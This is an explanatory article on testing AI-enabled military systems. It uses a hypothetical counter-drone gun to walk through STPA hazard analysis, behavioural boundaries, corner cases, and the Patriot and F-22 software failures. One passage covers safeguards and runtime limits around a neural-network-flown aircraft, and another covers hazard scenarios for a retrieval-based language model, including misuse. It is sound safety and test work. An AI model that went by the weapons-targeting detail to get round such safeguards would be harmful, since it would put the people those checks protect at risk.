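The counter-drone gun guards an airfield. Tracking software joins successive radar detections of the same object into a track. The classifier labels each track as a hostile drone, a friendly drone, a crewed aircraft or a bird. When a hostile drone enters the gun's sector, the arc of sky that the airfield commander has assigned to it, a five-second countdown appears on the operator's screen. The gun fires when the countdown ends unless the operator vetoes the shot.

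The authority has ruled out three outcomes:

- The gun fires at a crewed aircraft.
- The gun fires outside its sector, where there are hangars and a village.
- The gun continues to fire after a cease command.

Only the first outcome depends much on the classifier. The gun could fire into the village because a technician entered the wrong compass heading after a repair, or keep firing because a relay stuck, and a team that tested only the AI would miss both faults.

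### Losses and hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working back from the losses that people want to prevent to the conditions that could cause them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) notes that many accidents happen without any component failing, because the parts interact in a way that nobody controlled. It therefore treats safety as a problem of controlling how the system behaves rather than of preventing failures.

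Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006) applied an analysis of this kind to the US Ballistic Missile Defense System in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*. In a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy used the underlying theory to study a real case of the gun's first forbidden outcome, in which an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft on 22 March 2003. The Department of Defense now recommends STPA as one method for planning tests of autonomous systems.

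Analysts begin with the losses. A loss is damage to anything that the people with a stake in the system value, and they decide which losses are unacceptable. For the gun, these might be:

- L-1: Friendly troops or civilians die or suffer injury.
- L-2: A friendly aircraft is lost or damaged.
- L-3: The airfield has to close because of an attack.

None of these mentions the classifier, because Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components or causes so early. An analyst who wrote "loss due to misclassification" would probably overlook the wrong compass heading.

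The analysts next identify the hazards that could lead to these losses. They start by drawing a boundary around everything that the designers and operators can control. The gun, its software and its operator are inside, and the weather is outside. The control tower could be on either side. If the analysts put it inside, they can require the tower to warn the gun's operator before each helicopter takes off.

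Each hazard names the system, the bad condition and the losses it could cause:

- H-1: The gun fires at a crewed aircraft (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: The gun fires outside its sector (L-1, L-2, L-3).
- H-3: The gun continues to fire after a cease command (L-1, L-2).
- H-4: The gun leaves a hostile drone in its sector unopposed (L-1, L-3).

The first three are the authority's intolerable outcomes. In STPA they count as hazards rather than losses, because a burst fired towards the village might land harmlessly in a field. The authority left H-4 off its list, but the analysts keep it because without it they could satisfy every other line by recommending a gun that never fires.

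Stating the opposite of a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the gun must not fire outside its sector". A second type of constraint applies once the hazard has occurred, such as "if the gun fires outside its sector, something must detect this and stop it". The handbook advises leaving the means open at this stage, because committing early to one device can lead designers to overlook a better one.

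### Who controls what

The second step is to draw a control structure, a diagram of who can command whom and what information comes back. Every controller, whether a person or a program, works from a process model, its current picture of the situation. The fire-control software's model might include the entry "track 14, hostile drone, 900 metres".

| Controller | Commands | Information received |
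|---|---|---|
| Airfield commander | Sets the sector, switches the gun on or off, orders a cease-fire | Reports from the operator and the control tower |
| Operator | Vetoes a shot, presses the cease button | Label, map position and countdown on a screen |
| Fire-control software | Aims the barrel, starts and stops firing | Tracks, labels, barrel angle, veto and cease signals |

The drawing alone can expose flaws, such as a controller that lacks the information to choose a safe command. The gun has two such flaws. Its operator sees the label but not the camera picture, so has nothing to check the label against. And when a helicopter is about to take off, the tower tells only the commander, not the operator.

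The diagram shows which commands people and programs can send, without assuming that anyone will obey them or that the messages will arrive.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

In the third step, analysts take each command and look for conditions in which it would lead to a hazard. They consider four cases: the controller doesn't give the command, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.

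| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: fire | A hostile drone is in the sector and in range (H-4) | The track is a crewed aircraft (H-1), or the barrel points outside the sector (H-2) | The track is a crewed aircraft and the five seconds aren't over (H-1) | Firing continues after a cease command (H-3), or stops before the drone is down (H-4) |
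| Operator: veto | The track is a crewed aircraft (H-1) | The track is a hostile drone (H-4) | The track is a crewed aircraft and the five seconds have passed (H-1) | Not applicable, because a veto is one press of a button |

Each entry describes the real situation, even if the controller's assessment of it is wrong. For example, the entry should be "The software fires while the track is a crewed aircraft" rather than "The software fires because the classifier mistakes a helicopter for a drone", because the second version covers only one possible cause.

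Analysts also keep an entry even if a safeguard might prevent the outcome. For example, the operator might veto a shot at a helicopter, but STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts consider the case where the operator is looking at another track.

According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), this step needs little change for AI. The hard part is interpreting the four cases, because whether a command comes too late often depends on people and their surroundings rather than on the number of seconds elapsed. A veto after four seconds is in time if the message travels instantly, but too late if the operator has to wait for a second person to confirm it.

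### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, analysts work out what could cause an unsafe command. The controller may have broken down, its decision rule may be faulty, another controller may have sent it a bad command, or its process model may not match reality. They also look for ways a controller could send a safe command that has no effect.

In one possible scenario for H-1, a helicopter returns at dusk with a failed transponder, the radio that broadcasts an aircraft's identity. A hostile drone crosses in front of it, and the tracking software confuses the two tracks. The classifier labelled the drone correctly, but the tracking software now attaches the label "hostile drone" to the helicopter. The operator sees a drone symbol on the screen, has no picture to contradict it, and lets the five seconds pass.

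The classifier in this story is never wrong about an image, so a test team could measure its accuracy on a million stored pictures without discovering the problem. This is a good reason to write whole scenarios instead of lists of faults. Leveson and Thomas call listing separate factors the most common mistake at this stage, because it hides how the factors combine.

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) gives an example with two controllers, an uncrewed aircraft and its remote operator. The aircraft is low on fuel but abandons its landing because it is slipping sideways at altitude and its software infers a dangerous crosswind at ground level. The operator could order it to land anyway, but has a report that the wind on the ground is fine and so expects it to land. The software has no ground measurement, and the operator doesn't know that it is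 using a different estimate. If the operator asked the aircraft to land again, it would only abandon another landing, with less fuel left.

Beginners find it hard to invent such stories. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for them, partly so that new analysts don't get stuck and partly so that reviewers can see gaps.

Machine learning also makes this step harder because analysts can't find flaws in a classifier by reading its decision rule. *RL-STPA* (2026), which covers controllers trained by reinforcement learning, points out that STPA's steps fit engineered components well but need reinterpretation for a trained neural network. For the gun, an analyst can write "the classifier labels a helicopter in smoke as a drone" but usually can't say why it would. The scenario is therefore a guess about which conditions are dangerous, and only testing can show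 whether it is right.

### A drone flown by a neural network

American testers avoided this difficulty in 2023, when the Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron was preparing to fly an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of neural networks trained in simulation. Bowers and Thomas treated the AI as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards around it could handle whatever it did.

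There were three sets of safeguards. The aircraft cut off the AI if speed or altitude exceeded set limits, and clipped any command that was too large. The AI's developers had trained it to stay within the limits, and it would disable itself if it exceeded them. A remote pilot could also take over at any time.

The analysis exposed weaknesses in these arrangements. The limiters checked each command separately, so they couldn't stop a dangerous combination of permitted commands, or a series of permitted commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely. Engineers couldn't easily change the altitude and speed at which the automatic cut-off worked, so the team could test it only by pushing the aircraft to its real limits. The remote pilot had no direct sign of what the AI was doing, and the message "autonomy mode" didn't always mean the AI was flying.

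The analysts did this work after the aircraft had passed its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews. They still found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures, according to the Department of Defense. These figures don't show how many of the issues would have caused an accident. Because the design was already fixed, the team had to use procedures to work around some problems, and Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis during design. The work took only 11 days, including training, in sessions of four, five and two days.

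The same assumption works for the gun. Even if the classifier might produce any label at any moment, steel stops on the mount can keep the barrel inside its sector, and a switch in the firing circuit can cut off the gun after a cease command, because neither device uses the label. Protection for crewed aircraft is weaker because it depends on the label and on an operator who can't see the target. The designers could add the camera picture to the screen and fit a transponder lockout, which stops the gun from firing at anything that identifies itself as a crewed aircraft.

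### A requirement that testers can check

STPA produces constraints in words, and others have to supply the numbers. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's brakes must engage within "TBD" (to be determined) seconds of landing. A testable requirement needs a measure, the conditions in which it applies and a limit.

Two of the gun's outcomes are fairly easy to put numbers on. Inspectors can measure how far the barrel turns before it meets the steel stops. For the cease command, the army might require the last round to leave the barrel within half a second of the button press, even under the heaviest network load. At ten rounds a second, that allows about five more rounds.

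The limit for firing at crewed aircraft takes some arithmetic. Suppose the authority will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the gun does this during its service life. At 40 passes a day for twenty years, that again means no more than about 1 pass in 290 million. No test programme could check that figure directly. But three layers now protect each aircraft, and engineers can give each layer its own target:

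- The transponder lockout fails to block a shot in 1 pass in 1,000.
- The software, from radar to fire command, wrongly decides to fire in 1 pass in 30,000.
- The operator fails to stop a wrong shot 1 time in 10.

If the layers fail independently, the combined rate is 1 in 1,000 × 30,000 × 10, or 1 in 300 million, which just meets the target. The requirement for the software could then look like this:

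| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | The software issues a fire command against a crewed aircraft, whether or not a round would hit |
| Measure | Events divided by passes, with the lockout switched off and the operator instructed not to intervene |
| Conditions | Every type of helicopter and light aircraft that uses the airfield, at 300 to 3,000 metres, by day, at dusk and at night, in clear air, rain and snow, with and without drones nearby |
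| Limit | No more than 1 in 30,000 in each combination of conditions |

Because the event is a command, testers can count it with an unloaded gun or in simulation. Switching off the other layers prevents an alert operator from hiding the software's errors.

The limit applies to each combination because the average error rate can be within the limit even when the rate for one combination is far above it. Suppose nine passes in ten take place in clear daylight without errors, and the rest take place in snow at dusk, where the software errs in 1 pass in 5,000. The average is then 1 error in 50,000 passes. The gun would meet an average limit of 1 in 30,000, but its error rate in snow at dusk would be six times that limit.

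The weak point in the arithmetic is the assumption that the layers fail independently. A helicopter with battle damage may have no transponder signal, so the lockout can't protect it. Its chance of being fired on is then 1 in 300,000 per pass, even if the other layers work as usual. They may not, because a damaged helicopter also flies an odd path and trails smoke. The authority therefore needs a separate requirement for damaged aircraft, with its own limit.

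### Failure path testing

Testers also have to try the scenarios. The Department of Defense recommends failure path testing for this. A failure path is a sequence of events that could lead to an error or an unwanted result. Testers deliberately create those events and watch whether the system recovers, falls back to a safer mode or fails badly.

For the confused tracks, they might proceed like this:

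1. They replay recorded radar data in which a drone crosses in front of a helicopter, and check whether the software attaches the drone's label to the helicopter.
2. If it does, they vary the crossing angle and the gap between the two aircraft to find out when this happens.
3. They feed the same data to a complete gun with an empty barrel, and check whether the software notices the sudden change in the object's size or speed and holds fire.
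4. They seat real operators at the screen, without telling them which passes contain a confused track, and count the vetoes that arrive in time.
5. After the engineers fix the fault, the testers add the case to the set that they repeat after every software change.

The third check matters because a safe design needn't prevent every confusion. It could label the track "unknown" and wait.

The guidebook's examples of failure conditions are mostly ordinary software faults, such as invalid input, crashes, lost network connections and overloaded memory. These often produce an error message, but a wrong label doesn't, because the software handles "hostile drone" the same way whether or not it is true. Without the scenarios from STPA, a team could test all the standard faults and never test the confused tracks. The department also concedes that mapping every failure path in a complex system is difficult,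 and that some tests will raise false alarms while others miss faults that don't show up immediately.

### A language model that retrieves documents

Text systems need a different list, but analysts can write it using the same method. In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) applied STPA to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. They work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and did the study for the Pentagon's developmental test office. Their fictional example moves intelligence analysis to a business setting, where an analyst studies competitors.

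They found that even experts struggled to list hazards from a blank page, that long lists overwhelmed the people who had to set priorities, and that existing lists of AI risks often contained nothing testers could test. So they modelled the path from a user's question, through the answer and the user's decision, to the possible harm. From this they derived six scenarios. AI specialists rate how likely the technology is to cause each scenario, and users rate how badly each one would hurt their mission.

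| Scenario | Technical risk | Effect on the mission |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate |
| A user puts the system to an unauthorised use | Low | Moderate |
| A harmless question produces unacceptable content | Low | Low |
| Nobody notices a poor answer | High | High |
| The user notices a poor answer but can't correct it | Low | High |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate |

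The ratings are for an invented case, so they illustrate the ranking method and don't measure how dangerous such systems are. Still, the unnoticed error plausibly ranks highest. For a military planning aid, that error might be a false enemy position that passes from a summary into an order.

The researchers match each scenario to tests at several levels, depending on how much access the testers have. For the unnoticed error, testers with access to the components can measure whether the program retrieves the right passages and whether its answer is faithful to them. Testers who have only the finished product can still test its users. They might plant a false bridge location among the documents, ask twenty officers to plan a march, and count how many send their troops to the wrong place.

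Charnetzki and Pomales intend these six general scenarios as a template to fit to each program, so each system still needs its own list. For example, "nobody notices a poor answer" isn't yet an intolerable outcome, because an authority would have to say which poor answers it means.

### The 565 questions

The largest general list comes from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) lists 565 "risk elements" drawn from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. It groups them into 13 dimensions, including command and control, legal accountability, the presence of protected people, the adequacy of testing, and the length and geographic extent of a mission.

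Each element is a question, so that officials can turn it into a requirement with the word "shall". For example, "Can the operator stop the weapon once it has begun to fire?" would become "The gun shall stop firing within half a second of a cease command." The researchers want the Pentagon to make such safeguards a key performance parameter, one of the requirements a programme most needs to meet. They also suggest that commanders use the questions as a checklist before an operation.

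A list of this size is a useful check on STPA because it contains worries that a small team might miss. Mission length is one example. The gun's analysts may have assumed a six-week deployment, but if the gun stays for a year, its classifier may have to work in fog, which nobody included in the conditions. But 565 questions can't show which three outcomes matter most at this airfield, and a tired official could tick every box without thinking about possible accidents. It is probably best to do the STPA first and use the checklist afterwards, so that the analysts don't rely on it in place of their own thinking.

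### How far to trust the analysis

The quality of an STPA depends heavily on the people who do it. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested STPA and two other methods by checking whether analysts got the same results when they repeated the work and whether those results matched a reference analysis. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but the method's reliability and validity were only weak to moderate. The other two methods did no better, so this isn't a reason to choose one of them instead.

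Using more people seems to help. Dallat and Salmon studied one of those rivals, Net-HARMS, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. Individual participants did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their analyses. Experts also judged that some apparent false alarms might be real risks. If this carries over to STPA, which is uncertain, an army should have two teams analyse the gun separately and then merge their lists. That would take perhaps another week of work, which would cost far less than a helicopter.

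Another complaint is that STPA yields no probabilities, which officials need when they compare risks by severity and likelihood. The Department of Defense lists this among STPA's limitations. Leveson and Thomas reply that nobody can know how likely a hazard is before engineers have designed the system in detail, or even afterwards if it relies heavily on software. They add that people estimate rare events badly, and that real projects have dismissed hazards as very unlikely when STPA showed plausible ways they could happen. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), an MIT thesis, similarly criticises the Pentagon's risk matrix because it tends to leave out hazards that nobody can quantify.

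This reply is convincing about what belongs on the list, but it doesn't help an official who needs to know how often the gun will fire at helicopters before deciding whether to field it. Figures like the 1 in 30,000 have to be based on a decision about acceptable risk, and trials are needed to show whether the gun meets them.

Completeness is the hardest problem. According to the handbook, the four types of unsafe command are "provably complete", which seems logically right. A controller either gives a command or doesn't, and if it does, the command can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But having every type doesn't guarantee that the analysts will list every relevant condition. For example, "fires while the track is a crewed aircraft" covers every accident in which the system fires on a crewed helicopter, but it doesn't include conditions such as dusk, smoke or a crossing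 drone. The analysis also covers only the commands in the diagram. If the analysts forget to include a contractor's ability to update the software remotely, the tables won't cover an update during an attack.

A finished STPA can miss some of the gun's dangerous behaviours, so testers still have to search for conditions that nobody thought of and add what they find to the analysis.

### Who writes the list and who signs it

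The developers shouldn't decide alone what the gun must never do, even though they know best how it works. Leveson and Thomas leave it to the stakeholders to define which losses are unacceptable, and here the stakeholders include the people the gun might shoot. At least one helicopter pilot should therefore help to write the list, along with operators, safety engineers, a lawyer, the developers and the airfield's traffic controllers.

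The test lead should also take part from the start, when a tester can still object that "the gun must be safe near aircraft" gives no way to measure safety, and get the wording changed. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) has the test lead work through a checklist of requirements with the programme manager and specialists. One item is whether the requirements define what the system does outside the AI model's safe operating bounds. If the programme office hasn't set limits for the hardware, the paper advises testing the hardware until it fails.

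An official with the authority to accept the risk if the gun misses a limit should sign the list. The programme manager is a poor choice to sign alone, because a strict limit could delay the manager's own programme. The airfield commander should sign too, since the limits rest on the commander's traffic figures and choice of sector. Testers shouldn't sign for the risk. Their job is to confirm that they can test each line, and later to report whether the gun passed.

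All of them should sign before the trials begin. The Department of Defense advises programmes to document their risk tolerance and acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment, but by then the trial results may be known, and officials may be tempted to set the limit just above what the gun achieved. The signed list also needs a date and a place. If the same gun moves to an airfield with 80 passes a day instead of 40, the acceptable rate per pass falls by half.

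Whether outsiders should see the list is less clear. Stumborg and colleagues want their general list of risks to be as public as possible, to build trust and attract allies. An army could publish the gun's three forbidden outcomes for the same reasons. But it would have good reason to keep the sector secret, because an enemy who knew where the gun couldn't fire would send drones in from there.

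## What a boundary is

The edge of the gun's sector is a boundary that the airfield commander draws on a map. Testers use the same word for three other limits, and an official who confuses them may approve a weapon for conditions in which it fails. The four limits are:

- The limit of the operating envelope. The envelope is the declared range of conditions in which an authority has approved a system for use. Engineers who work on self-driving cars call it the operational design domain.
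- The limit of the training data, beyond which the developers had no examples to show the model.
- A behavioural boundary, a place in the space of conditions where a small change switches what the system does.
- A limit of authority, which restricts when, where and against which targets the system may act.

Officials write the envelope and commanders set the limits of authority, so anyone with access can look them up. Wood points out that Directive 3000.09 requires temporal, geographic and operational constraints on autonomous weapons. Developers fix the limit of the training data when they collect their images, though they may never measure it. A classifier's behavioural boundaries result from training and nobody chooses them, so testers have to find them by experiment.

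### One helicopter and four limits

Suppose a helicopter with a failed transponder flies straight towards the gun at 60 metres a second. From the front a helicopter is narrow, and at long range it covers only a few pixels. The army has approved the gun for aircraft at 300 to 3,000 metres, the developers' pictures stop at 2,400 metres, and the commander lets the gun fire out to 2,500 metres. The classifier recognises this helicopter at up to 1,900 metres and labels it a hostile drone beyond that.

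| Distance | Inside the envelope | Training pictures | Label | Permission to fire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3,000 m | No | No | Hostile drone | No | No shot |
| 2,500 to 3,000 m | Yes | No | Hostile drone | No | No shot, despite the wrong label |
| 2,400 to 2,500 m | Yes | No | Hostile drone | Yes | The countdown starts |
| 1,900 to 2,400 m | Yes | Yes | Hostile drone | Yes | The gun fires |
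| 300 to 1,900 m | Yes | Yes | Crewed aircraft | Yes | The gun holds fire |

The five-second countdown starts at 2,500 metres, so the gun fires when the helicopter is 2,200 metres away. At that distance the gun is inside its envelope and has permission to fire, and the target resembles those in its training pictures. The danger comes from the 1,900-metre behavioural boundary, which is not in any of the gun's documents.

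If testers find this boundary, the commander can forbid shots beyond 1,900 metres. This shortens the range by 600 metres, which leaves 12 fewer seconds to shoot at a drone approaching at 50 metres a second. The 1,900-metre figure also holds only for this type of helicopter, seen from the front in this light. In snow the label might switch at 1,200 metres. When two conditions vary, the boundary can be drawn as a line on a chart, but with ten it is a surface with too many dimensions to draw.

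Measurements from civil aviation suggest that such gaps are common. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. Their envelope was a cone of approach paths, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out and within 4 degrees of the centreline, with limits on how far the aircraft could tilt. The model made an error on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 test pictures. Pictures outside the envelope accounted for 4.6 percentage points of this, and pictures inside it for the other 15.6. When the researchers also removed pictures whose brightness, colour or detail was unusual compared with the training data, 12.7 points remained, so nearly two-thirds of the errors happened within both limits.

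These figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers strictly counted a box drawn too loosely around the runway as an error, and their checks were simple. But the mismatch also ran in the other direction, since only 64 per cent of the original training pictures lay inside the envelope the model was meant for.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses road signs to explain how the gaps arise. A Chinese sign is outside the envelope of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned the sign because few training pictures show it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score.

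Every classifier has to switch from one label to another somewhere, so a behavioural boundary isn't a fault in itself. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, describe the boundary as a set of pairs of very similar inputs, where the system handles one input in each pair correctly and the other wrongly. A good handwritten-digit classifier misreads a "5" only when it is so distorted that people can't read it either, whereas a poor one misreads some clear fives. They judge a system by whether its boundary runs through inputs it ought to handle. By that standard, it doesn't matter if the gun's classifier confuses two specks six kilometres away, but a switch at 1,900 metres is a defect.

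### Edge cases and corner cases

An edge case is a rare or extreme situation at or near the limit of what a system was designed or trained for, such as a helicopter at 2,950 metres on a clear day. A corner case is a situation in which several conditions are extreme at once, such as a helicopter at 2,950 metres, at dusk, in heavy snow. Engineers often use the two terms interchangeably, but there are far more corner cases. Ten conditions, each with a low end and a high end, have 20 edges and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, corners at which all ten are extreme.

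Extreme conditions are also more common than the names suggest. Suppose each of the ten conditions counts as extreme in the outer tenth of its range, and that all ten vary evenly and independently. The chance that none is extreme during a given pass is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so roughly two passes in three involve at least one extreme. About 7 per cent involve three or more, which is nearly three of the airfield's 40 passes a day. Real conditions aren't independent. Snow, cold and a low sun arrive together in winter, so these combinations would be even more frequent for some weeks. A team that varied one condition at a time and kept the others ordinary would test none of these combinations.

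Officials make this worse by writing envelopes as separate ranges. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) defines the envelope for a learned model as a minimum and maximum for each of 14 flight parameters. These limits are easy to check in flight, and the software marks its output as invalid whenever an input is outside them. But approving separate ranges also approves every combination of values within them, including combinations of their extremes. An army that clears the gun for "300 to 3,000 metres" and for "clear air, rain and snow" has cleared it for snow at 3,000 metres, whether or not anyone has tested that combination.

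### Boundary-value testing in ordinary software

Software testers have a standard technique for checking limits, which Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, set out step by step. The gun's software includes an ordinary hand-written rule that it may engage only tracks at 300 to 3,000 metres. If the radar reports distance in whole metres, the testers would proceed like this:

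1. They list the possible values, here 0 metres and upwards.
2. They divide these into groups that the program should treat alike: 0 to 299 (too near), 300 to 3,000 (accept), and 3,001 and above (too far).
3. They take the lowest and highest value of each group, which gives 0, 299, 300, 3,000 and 3,001.
4. For a stricter test they add the neighbours of those values: 1, 298, 301, 2,999 and 3,002.
5. They run one test for each value.

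Ten tests are enough because programmers tend to make their mistakes at these points, for example by typing "less than" where they meant "less than or equal to". Hamburg and Roman examined ten wrong versions of a single comparison. The two values on either side of the limit exposed eight of them, and the values one step further out exposed the other two.

The technique needs a written limit and ordered values. It also assumes that if a program treats 500 and 700 metres alike, it treats every distance between them the same way. It handles one variable at a time, and Hamburg and Roman say that it doesn't readily apply when behaviour depends on several variables together, which calls for an extension known as domain analysis.

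Even in ordinary software, some boundaries come from how a computer stores numbers rather than from a written requirement. One such boundary caused a deadly military failure in 1991, and another may have caused a less serious one in 2007.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air defence battery was guarding the nearby air base but did not engage the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

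After the radar detected a Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next. The radar then examined only that patch of sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and on the time, which the computer stored as a whole number of tenths of a second since the system was last switched on. The computer multiplied that number by 0.1 to convert it to seconds.

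Binary notation can't express 0.1 exactly, just as decimal notation can't express one third. The binary digits run 0.000110011001100… without end, and the Patriot's registers held only 24 bits. If the computer keeps the digit before the point and 23 after it, the stored value is too small by about 0.0000000954. The clock counts 36,000 tenths of a second in an hour, so the error grows by 36,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.0034 seconds, for every hour of running. This reproduces the errors in GAO's table:

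| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The distances are GAO's and correspond to a missile flying at about 2,000 metres a second, somewhat faster than the speed GAO quotes for a Scud. The last column extends a measurement that Israeli crews made after 8 hours. According to the Patriot project office, the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. So the error grew smoothly, by a few metres an hour, until at about 20 hours the battery abruptly could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

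The Patriot's designers meant it to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and to move after a few hours in one place. In the Gulf it stayed in place and faced missiles flying at about 3,750 miles an hour. The project office received the Israeli data on 11 February. Officials thought the Israeli practice of running for 8 hours or more was unusual, and they didn't calculate how long a battery could run before it failed, although this required only one multiplication. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without giving a number. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have cleared the error by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

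To find the fault, a tester would have had to vary both the running time and the target's speed. GAO explains that the shift is proportional to both. Against an aircraft at 1,500 miles an hour, the shift would grow only two-fifths as fast, so if the gate were the same size, tracking would fail after about 50 hours instead of 20. A team that left a Patriot on for a whole day and then flew a jet past it would have seen nothing wrong. The fault was in a corner of the test conditions, where the running time was long and the target was fast. The team could have tested that corner in less than a day by setting the clock's count forward to 720,000 tenths of a second (20 hours) and replaying a missile's track. The Army ran an endurance test after the war.

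### The F-22s at the date line, 2007

The Patriot crews went past a limit that the designers never expected them to reach. The six F-22 fighters whose computers crashed at the International Date Line in February 2007 were flying from Hawaii to Japan, as any long-range aircraft might. According to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007), several pilots tried to restart the computers and failed. One of them reached the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, from the air, but that didn't help either. The jets followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii.

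Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* reproduces a CNN interview with retired Major General Don Shepperd, who said the pilots had no attitude reference, the instrument that shows which way is up. He thought they could have been in serious trouble in bad weather or without the tankers. He blamed an error in a couple of lines of code and said engineers fixed it within 48 hours.

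The Air Force never published the cause. Its own news report, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), mentions only a software issue that affected navigation. When FlightGlobal asked about the date line, the service declined to discuss systems or locations. Time reported that none of the aircraft's 1.7 million lines of code dealt with the crossing, and linked the failure to the change of date. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* suggests instead that the trigger was longitude, which jumps from 179.99 degrees west to 180 degrees east at the date line.

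Nobody outside the programme can confirm the longitude explanation, but a simple example shows how such a failure could happen. Programs often store west longitudes as negative numbers and east longitudes as positive ones. An aircraft that moves from −179.99 to +179.99 degrees has flown about two kilometres, but a program that simply subtracts one number from the other gets 359.98 degrees, almost a full circle of the Earth. The aircraft's calculated speed would then be far too high, and any software that used that speed could fail.

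To find this fault, a tester would have had to vary longitude across the 180-degree line and, in a separate test, vary the date. On the route to Japan both change at the same place, so the flight couldn't show which change caused the failure. On a test bench, a tester can easily feed the computers false positions on either side of the line while the date stays the same, then hold the position still and run the clock past midnight. The bench would have needed the navigation, communications and fuel systems connected, because the most worrying part of the failure was how far it spread.

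The largest and smallest values of longitude are textbook boundary values, and a tester could have listed them without knowing anything about the F-22's code. An Air Force colonel told reporters afterwards that such problems only emerge when pilots really fly the aircraft, which is true of many surprises but may not be true of this one.

### Boundaries that nobody wrote down

Once engineers understood the Patriot's clock error, they could predict every failure it would cause. The error grew in proportion to how long the system had been running, so a single measurement at 8 hours was enough to place the boundary at 20 hours. Testers can rarely make such predictions for a learned function. If the gun's classifier mislabels a helicopter at 2,000 metres, they can't calculate from that mistake where else it will fail.

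The lack of an explicit specification also limits which inputs testers can check. If engineers estimate a helicopter's weight with a formula, they can calculate the expected output for any input. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* points out that they can't do this when a learned model replaces the formula. Testers then have to compare the model's output with real measurements, so they can check it only for inputs where those measurements exist.

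The idea of a neighbouring value also fails for images. A distance of 300 metres has two neighbours, 299 and 301, but a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 20,000, since any one of its 10,000 pixels can become a shade lighter or darker, and that leaves out every change to two pixels at once. Images also have no natural order, so there is no "largest helicopter picture" to test. Testers can put conditions such as distance in order, but the classifier's errors may not follow that order. A classifier could pass boundary-value tests at 300 and 3,000 metres and still be wrong in a narrow band around 1,400, where no condition is extreme.

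According to *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), machine-learning researchers test a model mainly to estimate how accurate its predictions are, while software testers look for weak points and boundary conditions. Average accuracy doesn't show where a boundary is, and the software testers' methods rely on predefined rules that a learned model doesn't have. In *Trustworthy Autonomy* (2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues therefore want testers to find out what drives a system's decisions before they measure its performance. Ideally the designers would make this visible from the start, but if they haven't, early tests have to reveal it.

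Testers can also search for the boundary directly, with algorithms that change an input step by step until the label switches. The input has to remain realistic, because a label that switches on an image no camera could take reveals little about the weapon. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, 2024) compared a new search tool with two older approaches and found that the older ones mostly produced corrupted or invalid pictures.

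The old methods still suit much of the weapon. Boundary-value tests work on the range rule, the sector limits, the five-second countdown and the clock, all of which programmers wrote. A gun that guards an airfield may run for weeks without a restart, so its testers should set its clock forward to see how it behaves after that long.

### Setting an envelope from measured failures

Officials usually set an operating envelope using expert judgement. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a railway example in which specialists decided how bright photographs of a part should be, and allowed the part to appear up to 30 degrees askew and 5 millimetres out of place. These limits are clear, but they describe what the experts expect from the camera. The model may start to fail within them, for example when the part is 20 degrees askew.

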